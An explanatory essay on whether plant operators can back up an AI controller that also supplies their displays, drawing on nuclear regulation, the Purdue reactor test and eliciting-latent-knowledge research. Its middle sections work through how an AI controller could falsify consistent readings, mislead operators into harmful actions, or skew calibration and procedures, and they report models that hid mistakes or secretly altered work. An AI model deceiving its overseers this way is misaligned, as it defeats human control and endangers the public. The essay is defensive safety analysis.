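# Human operators as a backup to an AI controller that supplies their information

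## How an operator backs up an automatic controller

Automatic systems mostly control nuclear power stations, chemical works and other plants where a failure could harm the public. Human operators watch the process from a control room and can take over by hand. Safety analyses often count that ability as a backup, on the assumption that a person will notice when the automatic system fails and will operate a switch.

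An operator can back up an automatic controller only if the operator knows that something has gone wrong, and most of what an operator knows about a reactor comes through instruments. Engineers are developing AI controllers, learned systems that set or recommend control actions in a plant and may also produce what the operators see. If one such system ran the process and also supplied the displays, alarms, procedures and advice, the operator would still have a switch but might have no independent information showing when to use it. Much of the relevant evidence comes from nuclear power, where regulators examine the operator's role in detail.

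### The parts of a control room

Sensors throughout a nuclear plant measure temperature, pressure, flow, water level and neutron flux, which tracks the reactor's power. Automatic controllers compare these measurements with targets and adjust pumps, valves and control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction as they enter the core. A separate protection system shuts the reactor down (a "trip") or starts emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Licensing rules specify how separate the two systems must be.

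Operators deal with all of this equipment through the human-system interface, which consists of the displays, alarms, controls and procedures. A pump might have a metal handle on a panel in one plant and an icon on a screen in another. The handle and the icon are both part of the interface, while the pump itself is part of the plant.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, described the route from sensor to operator in a December 2025 report, *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*. A digital system first converts the sensor's signal into a usable form and sometimes calculates further quantities. A logic unit then compares the results with set criteria and determines whether to actuate equipment. Displays can draw on any stage of this route, but they most often draw on the signal processors and logic units. An operator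 at a modern screen therefore usually reads a processed signal, and some of the numbers are values that a computer has calculated from other measurements.

Alarms go through processing too. Designers choose the setpoints, and they may filter or suppress some alarms so that a disturbance does not overwhelm the crew with messages. A quiet alarm panel means that no alarm condition got through the processing, usually because nothing is wrong.

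### One manual action from start to finish

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of nuclear reactor, hot water from the core passes through large vessels called steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Pumps and valves must keep replacing the water that boils away. Suppose the automatic controller for one of these feedwater valves fails and the valve starts to close.

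1. The process changes. Less water enters the steam generator than leaves it as steam, and the level falls.
2. A sensor responds. An instrument compares the pressure near the bottom of the vessel with the pressure higher up and turns the difference into an electrical signal.
3. The interface shows the change. Electronics convert the signal into a level, the reading on the display drops, and an alarm sounds at the setpoint.
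4. The operator diagnoses the cause. A falling level could mean a closing valve, a failed pump, a leak or a bad sensor, so the operator compares feedwater flow with steam flow and looks at a second level reading and at the other steam generators.
5. The operator chooses a procedure that fits the diagnosis.
6. The operator switches the valve from automatic to manual and opens it.
7. The operator checks the result. Feedwater flow should rise and the level should recover. The indicated level may drop further at first, because cold water collapses steam bubbles in the vessel, and a crew that does not expect this could draw the wrong conclusion.

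If nobody acts, the protection system should trip the reactor on low level and start an auxiliary water supply.

The switch appears only in step six. Of the other six steps, one is the physical disturbance and five carry or use information. Wiring the switch straight to the valve and testing it every week would not make any of those five more reliable.

The NRC groups the operator's work into four tasks: monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning, and response implementation. Operators also have secondary tasks, such as finding the right screen, which take attention away from the plant. A crew can also monitor the plant without a screen, by sending a colleague to look at a valve or asking for a spoken report from another part of the plant.

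Mistakes in situation assessment are the hardest to recover from, because a crew that has misread the plant may take one wrong action after another, each of which fits its mistaken picture. If the crew understands the plant but turns the wrong handle, it has a good chance of noticing, because the plant will not respond as expected. In simulator experiments from 1991 that the NRC cites, 70 per cent of crew errors were errors of situation assessment. That figure is old and counts errors in simulated events, not accidents, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that crews find it harder to work out what the plant is doing than to carry out the right action.

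### Situation awareness, common-cause failure and diversity

Human-factors researchers call an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing situation awareness. The usual definition, which Mica Endsley set out in 1995, has three levels. At the first, perception, the operator sees, for example, that the steam generator's water level is low and falling. At the second, comprehension, the operator understands that the feedwater valve is closing while the turbine draws as much steam as before. At the third, projection, the operator expects the reactor to trip within minutes unless somebody opens the valve. A false reading at the first level undermines the other two, but an operator can also read every instrument correctly and still misunderstand the event.

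Operators judge the plant's state by combining current readings with what they already know. The NRC uses the term "mental model" for an operator's lasting understanding of how the plant works, which comes from education, training and experience. The operator applies this mental model to the latest information to build a "situation model" of the plant. A poorly trained operator can therefore misdiagnose the plant's condition even when the displays are good.

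A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail. For example, two operators might each have a screen showing the steam generator's water level, with both screens drawing on the same signal processor. If the processor freezes, both screens hold the last good value, so operators who compare them will find that they agree.

The usual defence is diversity, which means using different designs, technologies or principles so that one cause is unlikely to disable every system. In the same control room, an analogue meter with its own sensor and wire would keep moving while both screens were frozen. If the meter shared a sensor with the screens, it would still work if the processor failed, but not if the sensor did. A control room's diversity therefore depends on the fault being considered.

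### Analogue, mixed and digital control rooms

Most American reactors began with analogue control rooms. Operators there walk along boards of switches, knobs, meters, indicator lights and alarm tiles, and follow procedures on paper. In the classical arrangement, each measurement has its own point-to-point wiring, so a broken meter usually doesn't affect the others.

In a fully digital control room, operators sit at workstations, call up displays on screens, and work pumps and valves through software-based "soft" controls. The procedures may also run on the computer, in which case the operator can take an action directly from the procedure's page or authorise the procedure to carry out a series of actions. The newest American power reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, have control rooms of this general kind, which do not require AI.

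Many older plants have new screens set among the original panels. In January 2026, the NRC approved an instrumentation and control upgrade for the two reactors at Limerick in Pennsylvania, as Nuclear News reported. Surry in Virginia, one of the oldest American plants, is modernising in phases and has installed a full-sized training simulator with glass touchscreens, according to Nuclear News' *Power & Operations*. Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) describes digital technology in other US reactors as mostly confined to sensors. That seems too strong, given the mixed control rooms the NRC describes at operating plants.

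Digital systems can help an operator by monitoring the condition of equipment, diagnosing faults and estimating when a component will fail. But they put more software between the crew and the plant, which the NRC describes as a growing "distance". A single fault can also affect more displays, because one communication link may serve many of them, and a degraded link can remove the same information as a failed sensor. The NRC's analysis covers equipment that degrades or breaks but not sabotage or cyberattack, so it offers little guidance on a system that gives operators false but consistent information.

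### AI in nuclear plants in late 2026

No power reactor yet has an AI controller that both runs it and supplies all of its operators' information. So far, plants have mostly adopted software for documents. During 2026, nearly all of the 94 US reactors received an offer to build AI into their operations, and most accepted, according to an October article in IEEE Spectrum that IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI* summarised in Chinese. The operations involved are mainly searching records, preparing government filings and finding out how a plant solved a similar problem before.

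The Diablo Canyon plant in California was first, with a search tool that a manager there called a "copilot" and said was not a decision-maker. She estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures. The Markup (2025) reported that Trey Lauderdale, whose company Atomic Canyon makes the tool, said there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". By October 2026 his view was that people would stay involved in running plants for a very long time.

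Atomic Canyon (2026) announced in August that a successor, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), was available across the North American fleet. NIVA answers questions in plain language with citations to source records, and it finds reports of earlier events at other plants. It combines models trained on public NRC documents with private industry material such as operating records and corrective procedures, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). A troubleshooting module is in development. Nuclear Engineering International describes it as a move from finding documents to diagnosing equipment problems step by step with plant staff, which is step four in the feedwater example.

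AI is also entering operator training. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported on 6 October 2026 that Nuclearn, an AI company, and GSE Solutions, which makes plant simulators, had announced a partnership. Instructors will be able to write scenarios in ordinary language and generate session summaries, and the software will generate explanations of the plant's physics during training. Nuclearn separately plans AI-assisted decision support for operators. The training tools may matter more for a human backup, because operators form much of their mental model in simulators, and an error in an AI-written explanation could stay with them long after the session.

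AI control of reactors is at the research stage. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that learned controllers kept a very small simulated reactor closer to its target power than a conventional controller did when the power readings were noisy. Prototype AI advisers also exist, but one from Argonne National Laboratory had not been used in a commercial plant by April 2025, according to Mint's *Nuclear power is back*. Some officials want to go much further, and 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes a US Energy Department scientist's vision of AI taking over from people in power plants.

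### The Purdue test

The closest thing to an AI controller on a real American reactor is a test that researchers reported in July 2026. They used PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University whose output would run about ten microwave ovens. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a control system that linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a cloud service in Virginia. The system moved an auxiliary rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved a control rod by hand.

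The team first used an ordinary automatic control loop without AI, then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The reactor's own safety systems could override the controller in both stages. The laboratory's account gives no performance figures for the learned controller and does not describe what the operators at Purdue saw or how they could have intervened.

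*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the software copy of the reactor that Purdue uses for such work. Measurements leave the reactor through a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction. The twin's commands go to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, which moves its own small rod. They cannot reach the reactor's three control rods. The reactor's neutron detectors register the small rod's effect. When the team calibrated that rod, an operator held the reactor steady by compensating for each movement. If the July test used the same arrangement, as the auxiliary rod and the twin suggest, the operators had their own instruments and their own means of countering the AI. The test shows that a learned controller can adjust a real reactor within tight limits, but it did not involve operators who depend on the AI for their information.

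Other parts of the Purdue work come closer to that situation. The twin's main display combines live measurements with model output. A panel lists recommended actions with their predicted consequences, and the operator can send a chosen action to the test rig. A chatbot answers questions from operator logs, technical specifications and procedures, and shows the passages it used. If measurements drop out, an estimator can supply the automatic controller with predicted values instead.

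A related design from the same laboratory, described in slides from March 2026, also automates the choice of action (Chatzidakis, 2026). One set of models identifies the reactor's state and looks for anomalies. Fixed rules narrow the list of possible actions, and another model forecasts the effect of each. A scoring system then discards any action that would break a safety limit and picks the best of the rest. Together, the twin and this design cover most of the steps in the feedwater example, from the reading on the display to the movement of the rod. The reactor's console receives nothing from either, because the data diode blocks data from flowing back.

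## Why shared information can defeat a separate switch

If a power plant left out Purdue's data diode and let an AI controller supply the information on the operators' console, the operators might no longer be much of a backup, even with a hardwired switch.

A backup matters only when the main system fails, and an operator will use the switch only after recognising that something has failed. If the operator relies on the controller's information to recognise failures, whatever made the controller fail may also have made that information wrong. The operator is then most likely to be misinformed exactly when the switch matters, however carefully it is wired.

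The argument's most disputable step concerns where operators get their information. They usually learn something by other means, such as a phone call from the turbine hall or an old meter on the wall. Operators with shared displays may therefore still be useful, but their independence depends on what they can learn from those other sources.

*Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2010, classes common-cause failures as dependent failures, meaning that multiplying the separate probabilities does not give the joint probability. In its analysis, a common-cause failure needs a hidden fault that several systems share and a trigger that activates the fault in all of them at about the same time. Any element that supports more than one system is suspect unless compelling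 evidence clears it. An AI controller that also produces the displays is suspect on this test because it supports both the automatic control and the operator.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, raises this worry by asking whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

### Where false information comes from

The simplest source of false readings is a fault, such as a frozen processor, a wrong conversion factor, or a learned model meeting conditions unlike its training data. Faults aren't designed to deceive, and the false readings they produce often look odd. For example, an operator should be suspicious of a water level that stays perfectly still while the flows around it change. Errors are harder to notice when a learned model estimates the plant's whole state, because it may calculate every displayed number from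 the same mistaken estimate, and the numbers will then agree with one another.

An outside attacker can also corrupt the readings without touching the AI. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) considers an AI agent that tracks electricity demand and a language model that explains the agent's behaviour. The assumed attacker can change the incoming meter readings but has no access to the agent or the explainer, and wants the agent's estimate to drift while the explanations keep reporting normal operation. In the experiment, the false readings were off by 600 megawatts, about one and a half times the agent's usual forecast error. A much smaller error would have been indistinguishable from noise, and a simple threshold alarm would have caught a much larger one. The AI and its explainer could therefore both work as designed and still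 pass on the attacker's false information.

The remaining possibility is that an AI controller pursues a goal of its own and falsifies what the operator sees because the operator might interfere. It would not need to break in, because its job gives it authorised access to the displays. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that authentication and similar security methods do not stop insiders with authorised access.

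The current evidence for such behaviour comes from computer work, not from plants. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report simulations in which some models secretly altered their assigned work while presenting it as legitimate, or knowingly gave wrong labels. The researchers were looking for scenarios that would produce this behaviour. OpenAI has also disclosed cases in which its models hid mistakes or invented data, at least one of them during training, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*. Anthropic, however, found no attempt at concealment in four incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

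### What a shared cause does to the numbers

A small calculation shows how much the link between the two failures matters. All of its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the controller fails once in every 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act), and an operator with true information misses 1 in 100 of those failures. If the two kinds of failure are independent, both happen in 0.001 × 0.01 of demands, or once in 100,000.

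Now let *f* be the fraction of controller failures that also blind the operator completely. In that fraction the operator always misses the failure, and in the rest the operator misses 1 in 100 as before. The probability that both fail is

0.001 × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.01)

| Fraction of controller failures that also blind the operator (*f*) | Joint failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
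| 0.001 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 |

If every controller failure also blinds the operator (*f* = 1), the plant is only as safe as the controller alone. Even if only 1 in 100 controller failures blinds the operator, the chance that both fail is double what it would be if their failures were independent. If 1 in 10 does, the chance is about eleven times the independent figure, or roughly 1.1 in 10,000.

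Once *f* is well above the operator's own miss rate, lowering that miss rate barely reduces the joint figure. At *f* = 0.1, training that halved the miss rate to 1 in 200 would reduce the joint figure only from 10.9 to about 10.5 per 100,000.

AI displays might also make operators better at noticing failures, and the same formula can account for this. Suppose good displays and advice cut the miss rate tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. The gain disappears if *f*, the share of controller failures that also blind the operator, reaches 0.9 per cent. Below that figure, the plant is safer with the AI supplying the displays, provided the only concern is random faults. Relying on this would require good evidence that *f* is so small.

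Assuming that a corrupted display makes the operator miss every affected failure is a simplification. If the operator missed only half of them, the joint figure at *f* = 0.1 would be 5.9 per 100,000, still about six times the independent figure.

For random faults, *f* is a frequency. Engineers can try to estimate it from tests and operating records by counting how often the controller and the display fail together. If the equipment stays the same, next year's frequency will probably resemble last year's.

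An attacker, or an AI that wants to keep the operator from acting, can choose *f* and has every reason to falsify the display each time, so *f* will be close to 1 wherever falsification is possible. The adversary also chooses when the controller "fails", so the 1 in 1,000 can no longer be treated as a random failure rate. Ten thousand test runs without a false reading would be good evidence about random faults, but weak evidence about a system that behaves well during tests and differently later. For such a system, it is more useful to ask which readings the controller could falsify.

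### Reach

A controller's reach is every signal, display, document, device or person's belief that it can change, directly or through other systems. An engineer can trace it outwards from the controller. For example, the controller writes to a database, a display shows the data, an operator believes the display, and the operator turns a valve. All of these are within reach, even if no wire connects the controller to the valve.

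An instrument is within the controller's reach, in the sense used here, if the controller can change the reading without changing the quantity being measured. A controller that moves a valve also changes the reading on a level gauge, but it does so by changing the level, so the reading is still true and does not mislead the operator.

The controller's reach differs from the list of shared fault sources that an ordinary common-cause analysis produces. Suppose two display computers from different manufacturers, running different software, both show values from the AI controller. A bug in one will probably not affect the other, but the controller can falsify both. Two dial gauges from the same faulty batch share a fault source, even though no controller can alter either one. A plant needs both kinds of analysis because each misses problems that the other finds.

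The difference is greatest for documents and people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report counts proper training and well-defined procedures as protections because they help prevent the human errors that trigger hidden faults. It also lists maintenance mistakes as a source of such faults. If an AI drafts the procedures and training material, they may still prevent errors, but the AI can also influence their content.

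Bye discusses confinement, which means tightly limiting a system's inputs and outputs. His example, which a speaker presented at a US regulatory conference in 2024, is a learned controller for the level of a tank in the chemical industry. A conventional controller could not do the job, but the learned one worked perfectly once trained. Bye argues that because such a controller has limited input and output, engineers can test it for its intended use, and separate safety systems can deal with the consequences if it fails. A controller that only reads a level and moves a valve could not falsify the operators' displays. Bye also asks whether "hidden links" could defeat the confinement, and thinks there is probably no fixed answer.

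### A tank with three instruments

A tank is also a good place to see how much false information a controller can sustain. The level *h* in a tank with straight sides follows from what enters and what leaves:

*A* · d*h*/d*t* = inflow − outflow

Here *A* is the area of the tank's floor, and d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the level changes. Pasqualetti and colleagues use the same balance for the storage tanks in a city's water supply.

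Suppose a tank has a floor area of 2 m², a true inflow of 0.03 m³ per second and a true outflow of 0.05 m³ per second. It loses 0.02 m³ each second, so the level falls by 0.01 metres a second, or 0.6 metres a minute. Three metres of water will be gone in five minutes. The operator should open the inlet valve, but knows about the tank only from a level reading and two flow readings.

If the controller can write all three readings, it can show a steady level with equal flows. If it cannot alter one of the instruments, the outcome depends on which one.

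| Instrument the controller cannot alter | Level shown | Inflow shown (m³/s) | Outflow shown (m³/s) | What the operator can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Steady (false) | 0.04 (false) | 0.04 (false) | Nothing is wrong: the flows balance |
| Outflow meter | Steady (false) | 0.05 (false) | 0.05 (true) | Nothing is wrong: the flows balance |
| Inflow meter | Steady (false) | 0.03 (true) | 0.03 (false) | Nothing is wrong: the flows balance |
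| Both flow meters | Steady (false) | 0.03 (true) | 0.05 (true) | The level should be falling, so a reading is wrong |
| Level gauge | Falling 0.6 m a minute (true) | Any value | Any value | The tank is emptying |

One flow meter that the controller cannot alter may therefore not expose the false readings, because the controller can read the true value and adjust the other two readings to match it. The operator might still notice if the true flow is itself abnormal, for example because the outflow should never exceed 0.04, but checking whether the readings balance would not reveal the problem.

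Pasqualetti and colleagues prove, for a broad class of systems with linear equations, that no monitor can detect an attack if the readings match those of some normal operating condition. Equal flows and a steady level are normal for a tank, so neither a person nor another computer could detect the attack by studying the same three numbers more carefully.

Less skilful falsification is easier to catch. Suppose the controller freezes the level reading and leaves the two flow readings alone. At any single moment the readings are consistent, since a tank can be filled to three metres with any pair of flows. A minute later, the flow readings imply that the level has dropped by 0.6 metres, but the level reading has not changed. This is why Pasqualetti and colleagues find that checks that follow readings over time are much harder to fool than checks of a single moment.

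An operator could also disturb the tank, for example by opening a drain slightly and watching for the level to respond. That would catch an attacker who merely replays an old recording, but not one who can calculate the expected response and display it. One analysis found that monitors that inject test signals are no more powerful than monitors that only watch, assuming the attacker has complete knowledge of the system. An AI controller might come fairly close to having that knowledge, because it needs a good model of the plant to control it.

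The level gauge is different because it shows the quantity the operator has to protect. Whatever the controller displays for the flows, the operator can see that the tank is emptying. The gauge does not show the cause, so the controller could still send the operator to look for a leak when the inlet valve is at fault. Two accurate flow meters are a poorer substitute because the operator has to subtract one reading from the other, and neither meter would register water that escaped through a crack.

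All this assumes that someone looks at the gauge and believes it over the screen. Experimenters have tested how well people handle false displays of a simulated tank.

### Making the operator do harm

So far the false picture has kept an operator from taking a necessary action, but it can also lead an operator to take a harmful one.

In a variant of the example, the tank is in balance, with 0.03 m³ per second both entering and leaving, but the controller displays a level that falls by 0.6 metres a minute. The operator, following a sound procedure, opens the inlet valve until the inflow is 0.05 m³ per second. The true level now rises by 0.6 metres a minute, so a tank with one metre to spare overflows in 100 seconds. Meanwhile, the screen can show the level steadying, as the operator hoped.

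The separate switch makes this worse because it lets the controller affect equipment through the operator. A designer may have deliberately given the controller no command over the inlet valve, but the operator can command the valve and acts on what the controller displays. The more the operator can do by hand, including blocking automatic safety equipment, the more the controller can cause this way.

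The probability formula leaves out this danger because it counts only demands, the occasions when some action is necessary. An induced action can happen whenever the operators should do nothing, so there are many more opportunities for it.

The two dangers also call for different training. Operators who have learned to act quickly on any sign of trouble are less likely to miss a real failure but easier to provoke into a needless action. Operators who wait for confirmation have the opposite weakness. An unalterable level gauge helps with both dangers because it shows whether the tank is emptying. Automatic protection with its own sensors can also limit the damage, provided that the operator cannot switch it off in response to a false reading.

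### Slower routes through records and training

An AI that writes the material control room staff read or work from can influence the control room without being connected to it. The effects may appear months later, and an accidental error can reach the staff this way as easily as a deliberate one.

An AI could affect the level gauge through calibration, even though it cannot alter the gauge electronically. The gauge needs calibration from time to time. If the technician takes the reference values from an AI-written worksheet that is wrong by half a metre, the gauge will still show 0.5 metres of water when the tank is empty. The reading will fall at the right speed, so the gauge will appear to work properly, but in the example above the operator will have 50 seconds less than it suggests. This is a realistic case, since Bye notes that the Halden project was already using an early kind of machine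 learning for signal validation and instrument calibration in the 1990s.

Using AI to manage maintenance could also defeat the backup. An AI that sorts work orders might rank the gauge's repair as unimportant because the screen shows the same level, or might mark an overdue test as complete. Nobody would notice the problem until the screen was wrong and the operator turned to a gauge that had stopped working. Human reliability specialists have long studied failures that maintenance leaves hidden in a plant, and Bye reports that many discuss whether such failures will become more dominant. He gives the use of AI in plant design as one possible reason.

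A procedure can lead operators to disregard a working gauge. One example is a rule that operators should distrust an instrument when two others contradict it. The rule is sensible against random faults, because two independent instruments seldom fail in the same way. But if the AI supplies both of the other readings and they are false, an operator who follows the rule rejects the only true one. Training can have the same effect without a written rule. If the gauge is the broken instrument in every simulator exercise where it disagrees with the screen, crews will learn to ignore it.

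These influences can build up. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that rewrite their own supporting software. Each new version inherits the changes in the last, so tampering persists and can compound. Plant documents are only loosely similar, but each year's procedure is usually written from the previous year's, and the training course follows the procedure.

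One advantage of slow routes is that a document does not change while somebody checks it. Bye expects oversight to be easier for this kind of work because there is time to analyse the implications. That depends on checkers comparing the document with the equipment or original drawings, because a reviewer who asks the same AI for the source material has checked very little.

He also describes how a slow route could become a fast one. Many organisations use language models to search reports of past events, and the users are normally engineers with time to think. If somebody connected the same tool to an online advisory system, its output would guide operators during an event.

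### The SmartVault

If the AI controller has information showing that the displays are false, perhaps the operator could get it by asking. AI safety researchers worked through this idea in a thought experiment several years ago.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many devices in ways too complicated for people to follow. The AI includes a predictor that forecasts what a camera will show if a proposed sequence of actions is carried out. People judge whether the forecast pictures look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to pictures they would judge good.

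Most actions that lead to good pictures of the diamond might protect it. But tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake leads to equally good pictures. The AI could choose one of these actions without wanting to deceive anybody, because it searches for actions that lead to good pictures, whether or not they protect the diamond.

To forecast the picture from a camera that somebody has tampered with, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering, and the problem is to get the knowledge out. An obvious method is to add a part that answers questions, which the report calls a reporter, and to train it on simple cases where people are sure of the right answer. The trouble is that two quite different reporters would pass the training:

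- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal picture of the world into an answer. Asked whether the diamond is there, it answers "no" when the predictor has registered a theft.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the camera, and gives that as the answer. When the camera shows a diamond, it answers "yes".

Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so training does not favor either one. But if people sometimes mislabel a case, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

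Suppose engineers train an AI adviser for a control room on events that experienced operators have diagnosed from their displays. The adviser can get a perfect score by predicting what operators would conclude from those displays. If the displays are wrong, an adviser that works this way will confirm the operator's false conclusion, and the operator will mistake this for an independent second opinion.

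Christiano and colleagues also considered adding more cameras and sensors. They thought it sensible to have many independent sensors but were not satisfied with relying on them, because the approach might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They also disliked the idea of people having to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case. A plant designer has an easier task because there are a limited number of physical quantities to protect and engineers can inspect the wiring. The objection to sensors therefore seems weaker for a tank than for the vault, at least while the AI cannot reach the sensors through maintenance or persuade somebody to move them.

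*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) expressed optimism that a year would bring either significant progress towards a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Later work has produced test cases and partial methods. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides four text datasets in which the task is to tell whether success was real when several measurements all indicate it. The detection methods it tested left considerable room for improvement. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. The most effective way to recover the secret was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. That is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the secrets themselves and knew what a correct answer looked like.

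*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries another approach, training a model under supervision of varying quality in the hope that it will then behave as an ideal supervisor would want. The Alignment Research Center has moved towards examining how a model arrives at its prediction. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases where the model predicts a safe diamond from cases where it predicts tampered cameras, even though the pictures are the same. In 2026, Anthropic researchers still counted eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. For now, an operator who asks the AI whether its displays are true cannot be sure that the answer is based on anything other than the displays.

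### Whether partial independence is enough

An engineer might object that independence is always a matter of degree. The operator and the controller share a building and a power supply, and the same company probably trained the operator and configured the controller. No safety analysis requires complete separation, so it may seem unfair to require it for AI displays.

This objection is right for random faults, and the probability formula supports it. A plant with *f* = 0.001 is nearly as good as one with *f* = 0, and the money needed to remove the last shared component may be better spent elsewhere. Bye adds that existing methods of analysing human reliability may carry over to AI, since they start from the person's role rather than the machine's technology.

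The degree of independence is harder to express as a number when there is an adversary. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) models an attacker who can corrupt anything from one sensor to all of them, and treats all of them as the worst case for the defender. The number of corrupted sensors is therefore a rough measure of reach, but it also matters which sensors they are. In the tank example, the controller could alter two of the three instruments, and the operator learned what mattered if the third was the level gauge but nothing if it was a flow meter. A plant could leave 95 per cent of its instruments outside the AI's reach and still be badly exposed if the other 5 per cent were the ones that show whether the core has enough water.

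Partial independence can be enough if it covers the right quantities. Nuclear regulators have criteria for what a manual backup must be independent of, and these were developed mainly with equipment faults in mind.

### How long a false picture can last

Another objection is that the physical effects of a fault can expose a false display. A display can show a full tank indefinitely, but if the tank empties in five minutes, the pump below it will then draw air and make a noise, the equipment it supplies will heat up, and somebody will notice. Likewise, a power station's loss of output will be detectable on the grid it supplies.

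This limit makes an elaborate deception harder to sustain than the tank table suggests. The table has three readings, but a plant has thousands, as well as people who walk past the machinery. The controller would have to falsify or explain away each additional reading or observation.

However, the operator must learn the truth in time to act on it. If the operator needs two minutes to diagnose the problem and refill the tank, they must know that something is wrong by the end of the third minute, when there are still 1.2 metres of water left and the pump sounds normal. Finding out at the fifth minute may be acceptable if running dry only interrupts production, but not if the tank cools something that would otherwise melt.

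An adversary can also choose a slower change. If the inflow is only 0.001 m³ per second too small, the level falls by 3 centimetres a minute, and the false picture has to last 100 minutes instead of five. This gives people more chances to notice the change, though it is less noticeable at any one time. Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed a similar attack on a model of a water network, in which an attacker steals water from a reservoir while every reading stays consistent with normal operation. In a real attack, Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges while operators saw normal readings.

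In the reservoir example, anyone who stood at the edge with a measuring stick could discover the theft, but every instrument that reported to the monitor was either under the attacker's control or did not measure the level directly. Measuring the level directly also helps in the tank example, where a simple level gauge gives the operator nearly five minutes of warning and the sound of the pump gives almost none.

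## What nuclear licensing rules count as independent

Under American licensing guidance, a reactor with digital safety equipment should also have control-room displays and manual controls that a defect in that equipment is unlikely to affect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted this policy in 1993 to address design mistakes, and it offers only partial protection against an AI controller that supplies the operators' information.

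### The four points

A reactor's protection system normally has several redundant channels, so that one broken part cannot stop the reactor from tripping. But if every channel runs the same program, they all share its errors. Digital equipment can also combine functions that analogue equipment kept apart. Dorman, then the NRC's executive director for operations, pointed this out in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), when asking the commissioners to update the 1993 policy.

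They approved an update in May 2023. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* has four points:

1. The applicant must assess the plant's defence in depth (its successive layers of protection) and its diversity, and show that it has dealt with vulnerabilities to digital common-cause failure.
2. The applicant must analyse each postulated failure, using realistic assumptions, estimates of risk, or both.
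3. The applicant must show that the design reasonably prevents or mitigates each failure, or that the failure adds little risk. Otherwise the plant needs a diverse means, automatic or manual, of performing the same function or another that keeps it safe.
4. The main control room must have displays and controls that are "independent and diverse" from the digital system. Operators use them to start the critical safety functions by hand and to monitor the quantities involved.

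Critical safety functions are the ones that prevent a direct and immediate threat to the public. For today's water-cooled reactors, the NRC's examples are controlling the reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, sealing off the containment building and keeping that building intact.

Point 4 has become more flexible over time. In 1993, NRC staff wanted the displays and controls to be hardwired and "safety grade", meaning they met the strict standards for safety equipment. According to the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, the commissioners dropped the safety-grade requirement, though the words stayed in the text of Point 4, and accepted the hardwiring only as general guidance. An early version, which the National Academies reproduced, exempted existing plants from Point 4. The policy now applies to amended licences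 as well as new ones, so it covers an old plant that needs NRC approval for a digital upgrade.

In 2022 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted applicants to be allowed to use risk estimates under Point 4 too. Dorman called this impractical, because operators without independent displays and controls could not perform the critical safety functions by hand if the digital system failed. The commissioners loosened Point 4 anyway, adding "risk-informed" before "critical safety functions" and a sentence that lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant's design has "a commensurate level of safety".

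NRC staff apply the policy through Branch Technical Position 7-19, a guide for application reviewers. The current version is the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), the ninth revision. Applicants can depart from it but have to identify the differences and explain why their alternative is acceptable.

### Whether the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed the policy

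In May 2025 a presidential order, Executive Order 14300, directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The four points still appear to be in force in early December 2026, because the main rules that the NRC has finalised since then deal with other matters:

- Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes Part 53, a voluntary licensing route built around probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various accidents are and how much harm they would do. The commissioners had already directed in 2023 that the common-cause policy apply whichever licensing route an applicant takes.
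- FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* covers an October rule on reusing data from government demonstration reactors.
- National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* covers a November rule on licensing hearings.

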